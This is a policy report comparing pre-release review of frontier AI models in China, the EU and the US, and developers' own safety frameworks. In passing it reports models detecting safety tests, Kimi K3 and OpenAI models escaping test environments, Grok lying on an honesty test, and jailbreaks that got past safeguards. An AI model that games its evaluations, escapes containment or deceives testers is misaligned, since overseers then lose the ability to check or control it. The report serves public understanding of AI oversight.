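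It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models. These matter because a developer is unlikely to report that its own search for evaluators was half-hearted, but an employee or a rejected evaluator might.

In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer under these powers, or to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model.

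Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will never use its powers. Investigations take time, and a first penalty that failed in court would weaken later ones. But researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use the powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers the Commission might penalise under the AI Act are also American.

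The AI Office may also lack the staff to challenge a developer's technical claims. In July 2025 the Code's lead drafters praised the experts the office had hired but said it needed many more. They recommended 100 people for its AI safety unit and 200 for enforcing the Act as a whole. Judging whether a model is "similarly safe" takes much the same skills as evaluating it, so the office has to recruit from the same small group of evaluators whose scarcity the second exception addresses.

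## China's security assessment before public launch

In China, a company must pass a government review before it can offer a chatbot to the public, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lets a developer release a frontier model before the AI Office has read its safety report. The Chinese review has existed since August 2023, and more than 1,200 services have passed it. It mainly checks what a model says, for instance whether it calls for the overthrow of the state or demeans an ethnic group. Risks such as a model helping someone attack a power grid fall mostly under other rules, which are newer and partly still in draft.

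### From application to filing number

The legal basis is a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. It requires providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). The wording is vague, but it seems to cover any general chatbot, since a general chatbot will discuss politics with anyone who asks.

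The company assesses its service and applies to the internet office of its province. That office reviews the application and passes it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), for the final decision. Regulators collect information on training data, algorithms and safety controls, according to Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026). If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the service must display its filing number.

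Companies must pass a content assessment before they launch, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, so this filing requirement is a true gate.

The company can carry out the assessment itself. The national standard for these assessments is written for providers, but regulators and outside testing institutions can also use it as a reference. China has a strong gatekeeper but allows self-assessment, which is roughly the reverse of the EU's Code.

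### What the test requires

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, but its introduction says it supports the filing process, so applicants would be unwise to ignore it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities and government bodies.

The Standardization Administration of China's standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest concern commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

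To test for these risks, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, along with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. It then tests the model on random samples and compares the results with fixed thresholds. The table shows how these thresholds apply to two invented models.

| Test | Minimum sample | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
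| Acceptable answers, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 (93%) | 970 (97%) |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 940 (94%) | 975 (97.5%) |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 288 (96%) | 297 (99%) |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 12 (4%) | 21 (7%) |

A model has to meet every threshold to pass. Model A does. Model B gives fewer bad answers than Model A but fails, because it refuses 21 questions it should answer and the limit is 15. These questions include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China.

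Because the thresholds apply to averages, a model that gave a bad answer to every question about promoting terrorism but behaved perfectly otherwise would usually pass both tests. The main bank has to include only 50 questions on that risk, so a sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about 25 of them, and the model would score 97.5%. The refusal bank has to include only 20 such questions out of 500, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and the model's refusal rate would be 96%.

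The company also writes the test questions, so it knows them in advance. Volkswagen, by contrast, needed software to recognise an official test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again, but it does not clearly require the final test to use questions the model has never seen. It does call for companies to update their question banks at least monthly, and a regulator can ask its own questions.

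Even a regulator's questions may not reveal how a model behaves with ordinary users if the model can detect a test. The Next Web reports signs of this evaluation awareness in Chinese models and points out that a check before launch relies on the model behaving the same way afterward.

### How many services have passed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, according to the latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a lighter local registration, open to products that directly call a model already on file.

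National filings rose from 120 in May and June to 133 in September and October. A comparison with the earlier figures in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) shows that local registrations rose from 68 to 224 between the same periods. Much of the recent growth is therefore in products that use someone else's model.

These notices do not show how long approval takes, because they omit application dates. They also leave out refusals, so an outsider can't tell how often the CAC turns a company down.

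There is some evidence that regulators act against services that skip the review. In a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC listed public services without a filing or registration among its targets, and that June it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The total includes products with other violations, such as tools for faking people's faces and voices, so the number of unfiled services among them is unknown.

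Evasion should still be riskier in China than under New York's hiring rule, because anyone can open a chatbot and look for its filing number. Regulators can also suspend a service in serious cases, which costs a company more than a $500 fine if the chatbot is its main business.

### Products outside the full review

A company does not have to file if it builds a model for its own staff or research and offers no service to the public. This legal exemption covers internal deployment, however capable the model is.

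Products built on a filed model can lawfully get lighter treatment. A travel company that adds a filed chatbot model to its app can register with the local internet office, and must tell users the model's name and its filing or registration number. But the original assessment may reveal little about the new product. A model that passed its assessment as a chatbot might behave differently once the travel company lets it read emails and make payments.

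Under the standard, companies should repeat the assessment in-house after an important update. A company could therefore replace much of a model and be the only one to test the new version, unless the regulator intervenes.

The largest gap concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) for anyone to download. The standard covers services that a provider offers to the public through an app, a programming interface or similar means. Publishing weights does not clearly fit that description, and people who download them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Before the Ministry of Commerce proposed new export controls in October 2026, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argued that the government already had the power to limit such releases but had not used it.

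Under that proposal, companies would need a licence to export some AI technologies and could not export others. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft thresholds include 10^26 floating-point operations of training, two trillion parameters and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards.

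DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models, according to a state media account that The Business Times quotes in *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). By the same account, foreign customers could still use even a restricted model through an app or programming interface. The proposal therefore concerns who obtains the technology, and a company could comply without giving anyone a safety test result.

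These companies are not evading the content review if they stay within the exemptions. A company does evade it if it opens a chatbot to the public without filing, calls its product an internal trial while letting anyone sign up, or displays a filed model's number while running a different model. The last would be hard to catch, because users can look up the number but can't see which model is producing the answers.

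### The SemiAnalysis count

The review requires companies to test their services but not to publish the results. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis examined how much nine leading Chinese developers had published anyway. The Indian Express carried Reuters' report on the findings, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information that did not meet SemiAnalysis's definition of a result.

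A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a specific question, such as whether the model produced harmful text, resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards or had dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model did not count. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that the total consisted of 741 product models and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports.

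SemiAnalysis cautioned that companies may have run tests without publishing them, so the share of models tested may be higher than 3.6%. The figure also depends on how companies release models. If a company publishes a model in eight sizes and gives a safety result only for the largest, it gets credit for one release in eight. For reasons like this, SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies' safety by their percentages. The period covered also begins two years before the government review did. Reuters noted that the report gave no comparable figures for American developers.

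The finding on frontier models is harder to dispute because it does not depend on how sizes are counted. None of the major Chinese developers had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

### Strict about content

One scientist quoted in *Nature* described DeepSeek as coming from "the most regulated" AI company in the world. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* contrasts that description with a test by researchers at the China Media Project. Using a simple, years-old trick, they got accurate instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives from DeepSeek's model, and detailed ones from Alibaba's. They also tested DeepSeek's public website, where its additional safeguards should have been working. The test was informal, and people can trick American models too, but the results are poor evidence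 that China's gate stops models from giving dangerous help.

The assessment seems to have changed how Chinese chatbots respond. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* says that developers have to train their models to follow "core socialist values" to pass, and that filters cut off conversations about names and subjects the state considers sensitive. Companies would be unlikely to take these steps if they thought nobody would check.

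How strictly officials apply the rest of the standard is less certain. Its translators doubted that the more demanding parts could be enforced, given how fast Chinese companies compete and update their models. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), China favoured regulatory flexibility after ChatGPT's release so that its companies could catch up. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 safety index gave every Chinese company they assessed a D. They still thought China's binding rules on content labels and incident reports, along with its voluntary standards, made those companies more accountable in some respects than Western ones, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

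So the gate is probably strict about political content in public chatbots, but that does little to show whether a model is dangerous. The 31 risks include threats to national security and to people's health, which would cover some requests for weapons instructions. But a model that refuses such a request in the test can still have the knowledge, and a user who gets past the refusal will find it. The output tests do not measure how well a model can write an attack on a computer network, or whether it tries to escape from a test environment, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did at the UK's AI Security Institute.

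The Chinese government's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or gain access without permission. But SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no duties based on what a model can do.

Adding such duties might be fairly easy. Compliance Week argues that the existing review could cover dangerous capabilities without a new legal theory, as long as new standards defined what triggers closer review and what evidence a developer must file. Finding testers may be harder. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. CAICT, a government research institute, has tested Chinese models and found high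 risks in some, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute has anonymised most of the results.

Some developers have begun to limit dangerous capabilities outside the filing process. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The companies made these changes after the government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so the proposal may have influenced them more than the content review did.

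## United States government testing before release and the Fable 5 suspension

In China, a company must pass a government review before it launches a chatbot, but it can do the testing itself. In the United States, government evaluators test frontier models before release only if developers volunteer them, and the evaluators can't block a release. The government does have other powers, and in June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after launch, even though it had helped test the model's safeguards beforehand.

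### Voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department

The Biden administration set up the Commerce Department's testing centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with CAISI since 2024. On 5 May 2026, the centre announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, though its count of five leaves out Meta.

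Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets evaluators measure what a model can do, whereas China's tests mostly measure what it refuses to do. Staff from other agencies can join the testing, some of which can take place in classified facilities. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released.

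The centre gets its money from the government, so it does not depend on developers for business the way New York's inspection stations depend on drivers. But a developer that dislikes a result can still release the model, and the announcement describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements". No statute establishes the centre, so an administration could close it or change its job without Congress's approval.

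### Executive Order 14409

In early May, the White House was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release. The order President Trump signed on 2 June was weaker. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House had postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and that the final version cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

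The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

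A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners get early access partly so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before release to the partners, and the public release can be later still. American agencies also get access before any foreign government that becomes a partner. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests many of the same models, would have to wait for the partner release, if it qualified at all. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

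A threshold based on capability should stay useful longer than the EU's threshold based on training compute, but nobody can apply it without testing the model. A developer that never asks whether its model is covered may never find out. The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall below it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security officially share the work of building the test, but they are also part of the government, and the public can't see how much influence they have.

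The order bars reading its section on frontier models to authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. That limit applies only to the section itself, so the government kept its existing powers, including the export controls it used ten days later.

### Fable 5 from testing to return

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that narrower jailbreaks, which unlock some forbidden help in particular circumstances, affect every safeguard in the industry.

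Anthropic released Fable 5 and a companion model, Mythos 5, on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

As CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, the directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance. A company with hundreds of millions of users is unlikely to know each one's citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to check users' nationality.

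Export controls were poorly suited to the apparent problem. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous, American criminals could misuse it too, but the directive as written did not restrict Americans' access.

The directive cited national security but did not specify the concern. Anthropic understood from conversations that the government believed it had found a jailbreak, which was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Such requests are hard to police because programmers repairing software and attackers breaking into it both start by looking for flaws.

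Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers if it applied this standard to everyone.

The argument is sound if the standard was that a model must have no jailbreaks. If every model has narrow jailbreaks, all models would fail that standard, safe and dangerous alike. But the government may have used a different standard. The same jailbreak is more worrying in a more capable model, and a demonstration on simple flaws does not show what the technique would find in harder cases. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest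 in getting its product back.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, with new safeguards. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards fixed what had worried the government or whether the government decided it had overreacted.

### A gate with no published pass mark

Suspending a product after release can be reasonable. Regulators recall cars and ground aircraft they once approved, and a jailbreak discovered after launch is a fair reason to re-examine a model. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts.

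The government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Its testers may have missed the jailbreak, or they may have seen similar ones and considered them acceptable. Alternatively, the officials who issued the directive may have used a stricter standard than the testers did. Nobody outside the government can tell which of these happened. If the testers missed the jailbreak, the remedy would be better testing, but in the other two cases the government would need to agree internally on what counts as failure.

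A developer that does not know the standard cannot work towards it before launch. It also has less reason to spend money on safeguards if its model might be suspended anyway.

Secret criteria also make it hard for the government to show that it is treating companies equally. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were unresolved as of May. This doesn't show that the dispute influenced the directive, but the government could have answered suspicion that it did if it had published a standard that Fable 5 failed.

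There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A classified cyber test can use attack methods that the government would not want to publish, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. These reasons apply less strongly to the pass mark.

Publishing the threshold would tell foreign governments what level of cyber capability worries the United States, and a developer might deliberately keep its model's measured score just below it. The order classifies both the threshold and the test, and developers and researchers learn about the assessments only "as appropriate". This secrecy may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, since a developer that fails loses little. But if the government also uses the results to suspend models, developers need to know what would count as failure.

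### The framework finalised in August

The order also called for a voluntary framework for how developers and the government would work together, covering confidentiality, protection against insider leaks, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. The White House said it had met the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

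The White House then decided not to publish the framework, although the order does not classify it. An official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with companies. Axios reported that firms that were not invited did not know what it contained.

This secrecy is harder to defend than keeping a cyber test secret, because an attacker would gain little from knowing how long the government keeps a model or how it prevents leaks. Those details would be much more useful to a new AI company, which could use them to prepare for a review that its largest competitors helped to design.

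CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government's first response was 132 pages, nearly all redacted. The group's lead lawyer said it would keep pressing for the framework and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases. The government does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

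A developer can decline to take part, so The Next Web overstates the order's legal force when it calls the arrangement a de facto gate that companies can't publicly challenge. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also treats the framework as having mandatory implications, though voluntary in form. The Fable 5 suspension makes this easier to believe, because a developer that has seen the government take a competitor's flagship model off the market may not feel free to refuse an invitation, whatever the order says about licensing.

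The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in research centres that the government funds but outside organisations run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the standard and the assessments. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for money. But they work closely with the defence agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The Federation also wants the criteria for choosing trusted partners to be published, since publishing them would reveal nothing about the cyber test.

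### The centre's leadership, money and silence

The testing centre lost staff and visibility as its work became more important. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

The centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The head of its parent institute was also its acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

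The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports while they implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, members of Congress began asking about the pause. The centre still wasn't publishing in November, three months after the White House said it had finished the framework.

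Meanwhile, control of the centre was moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would transfer there and report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

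Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that political officials will alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Officials could also exaggerate a finding against a company they dislike. Published reports would help guard against both, because other researchers could check whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

A centre that is independent of developers can still depend on politicians, and without a statute it has little protection from them. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is not a substitute for a statute, because it is voluntary and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

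### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the government clearer powers over frontier models. They differ on who would evaluate a model and on what could stop its release.

| Bill | Who would evaluate or judge the model | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | A ban on deployment by developers that do not comply with the department's programme |
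| Bipartisan bill of June 2026 | Private verifiers licensed by the testing centre | A duty to publish a safety report first |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Homeland Security Department | An emergency order from the department |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |

The 2025 bill comes closest to a deployment gate. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and ban deploying them without compliance. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

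The June bill would give the testing centre a legal basis and set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry critics objected to the bill's audits and data-sharing rules. A House committee separately advanced a narrower bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

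The AI Kill Switch Act followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment. The bill would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). This would give the government a way to respond to danger but would not require a check before release.

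The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on bigger companies. A "very large" developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Such a developer would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess how it manages catastrophic risk, including from models it uses only internally.

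The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This standard is public but vague. Each verifier would propose its own tests and measures when applying for a licence. Developers would choose their verifier, so they could look for a lenient one, as medical device manufacturers could in Europe.

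The bill would reduce this risk by requiring licensing rules on conflicts of interest. The government would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But victims of catastrophic harm could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A verifier that was careless, as a Paris court found TÜV Rheinland to have been over the PIP implants, would not be liable to them.

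A verifier could not block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, or for 90 days at a time with a final one. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have received more information than it got in the June letter, because the Secretary would have had to describe the danger in the order and state the conditions for lifting the suspension. But courts generally could not review a provisional order, so a 19-day suspension like Fable 5's could have ended before a judge considered it. Congress would receive both provisional and final orders, but the Secretary would have to publish only the final ones.

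The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the Fable 5 directive, because the government could have argued that it was acting on a lesser security concern, which the provision would not cover.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* states that the bill is also meant to override similar state laws, including California's SB 53. The bill was still in committee as of early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any not passed by the time this Congress ends in January will lapse.

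### When the evaluator runs out of time

A gate with a deadline needs a rule for when the evaluator has not finished in time. The 1938 drug law let the applicant go ahead, and the executive order does much the same. It gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days, but no power to extend that period or hold the model back. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer only ten.

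Suppose the government has two teams that each take 20 days to test a model, and five developers submit models on the same day. After 30 days, when all five developers may go ahead, each team has finished one model and is halfway through another, and the fifth model is untested. Testing all five in time would take five teams, because no team can complete two tests in 30 days. Most of those teams would have little to do in a quiet month, which makes them hard to justify on a $10 million budget.

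A developer can also use up the testing period without openly refusing to cooperate. It could supply the model on the first day and the documentation on the twentieth, or replace the model with a new version halfway through. A better rule would start the testing period only when evaluators had everything they needed, and restart it after a significant change to the model.

The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to wait for a verifier before releasing a model. A developer would have to publish its own risk assessments by the time it released a new model, while the verifier would report separately, at least once every six months. A model could therefore be on sale for months before a routine report covered it, though the government could demand an assessment sooner.

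A verifier that missed the six-month deadline could lose its licence, because the bill lists failure to meet its obligations as a ground for revoking it. The developer would face no penalty for the late report as long as it had hired a verifier and given it proper access. This seems fair to the developer, but it also gives the developer no reason to hurry the verifier.

The bill has a bigger gap, because the duty to hire a verifier would begin no earlier than a year after the government licensed the first one with capacity for the work. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar gap for developers that can't find an evaluator.

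Making every product wait for a decision would close these gaps, but it could create a backlog like the EU's for medical devices. The executive order's sequence of releases suggests a compromise. If the tests were late, the developer could release the model to trusted partners but hold back the public release until the government had a result. However, the order sets no minimum time between the two releases, so a developer could make both on the same day.

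## AI developers' own release rules and the state laws that bind them

Without a federal law, American developers decide whether to release a frontier model mainly under rules they wrote themselves. These safety frameworks can work as deployment gates by specifying a dangerous capability, a way to test for it, and the safeguards that the company must have in place before release. But the company also runs the test, decides whether the model passed, and can rewrite the framework. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that break their own frameworks, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

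### From test to sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
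| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
| Self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning scores. It reports the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the model has reached the High threshold, a second report lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

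The group can't block a release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. Company leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Only the board can overrule the chief executive, who is also the person most responsible for the company's commercial success.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is an example of how much judgement the process involves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the preset thresholds on all three cyber tests. OpenAI wasn't sure that the model had reached High but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards. Testers then spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the monitor that blocks dangerous requests, and found six universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about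 ten hours.

OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the jailbreaks its testers had found, arguing that such methods were hard to discover and that it could still detect and ban people who used them. OpenAI may have been right, since the monitor was one of several layers of protection. But it did not state in the system card how many jailbreaks would have been too many, so an outsider can't tell whether the safeguards met a standard set in advance or OpenAI chose the standard after seeing the results.

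The Critical threshold also leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model that month. The 2025 framework did not forbid this, because it requires a halt to development only until OpenAI itself has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

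### Late reports and disputed exemptions

Developers struggled to follow their frameworks from the start. In 2024, OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its version of a system card, until about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a system card and published one in late August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside xAI could check the results at the time.

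A model may have been tested even if its report came late. But people were already using both models, and calling a release experimental does not make it less risky for them.

More recent disputes have been about whether a rule applied at all. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has investigated. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger risk when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time. That model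 may really have been more honest, but xAI knew the test and the limit while developing it.

The Google case concerned Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. In February 2026 Google released an update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later added that it had run extra evaluations and found the model safe to launch.

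A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, though the timing doesn't prove it. Even if Google's account is correct, its own rule seems to require new evaluations after an increase of that size, and Google pointed the public to the old ones.

### Rewriting the rule

A developer can change a framework it finds inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, once the firmest of the frameworks, committed the company to put specified safeguards in place when a model reached a given capability, or else pause. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause development when it could not meet its safety thresholds.

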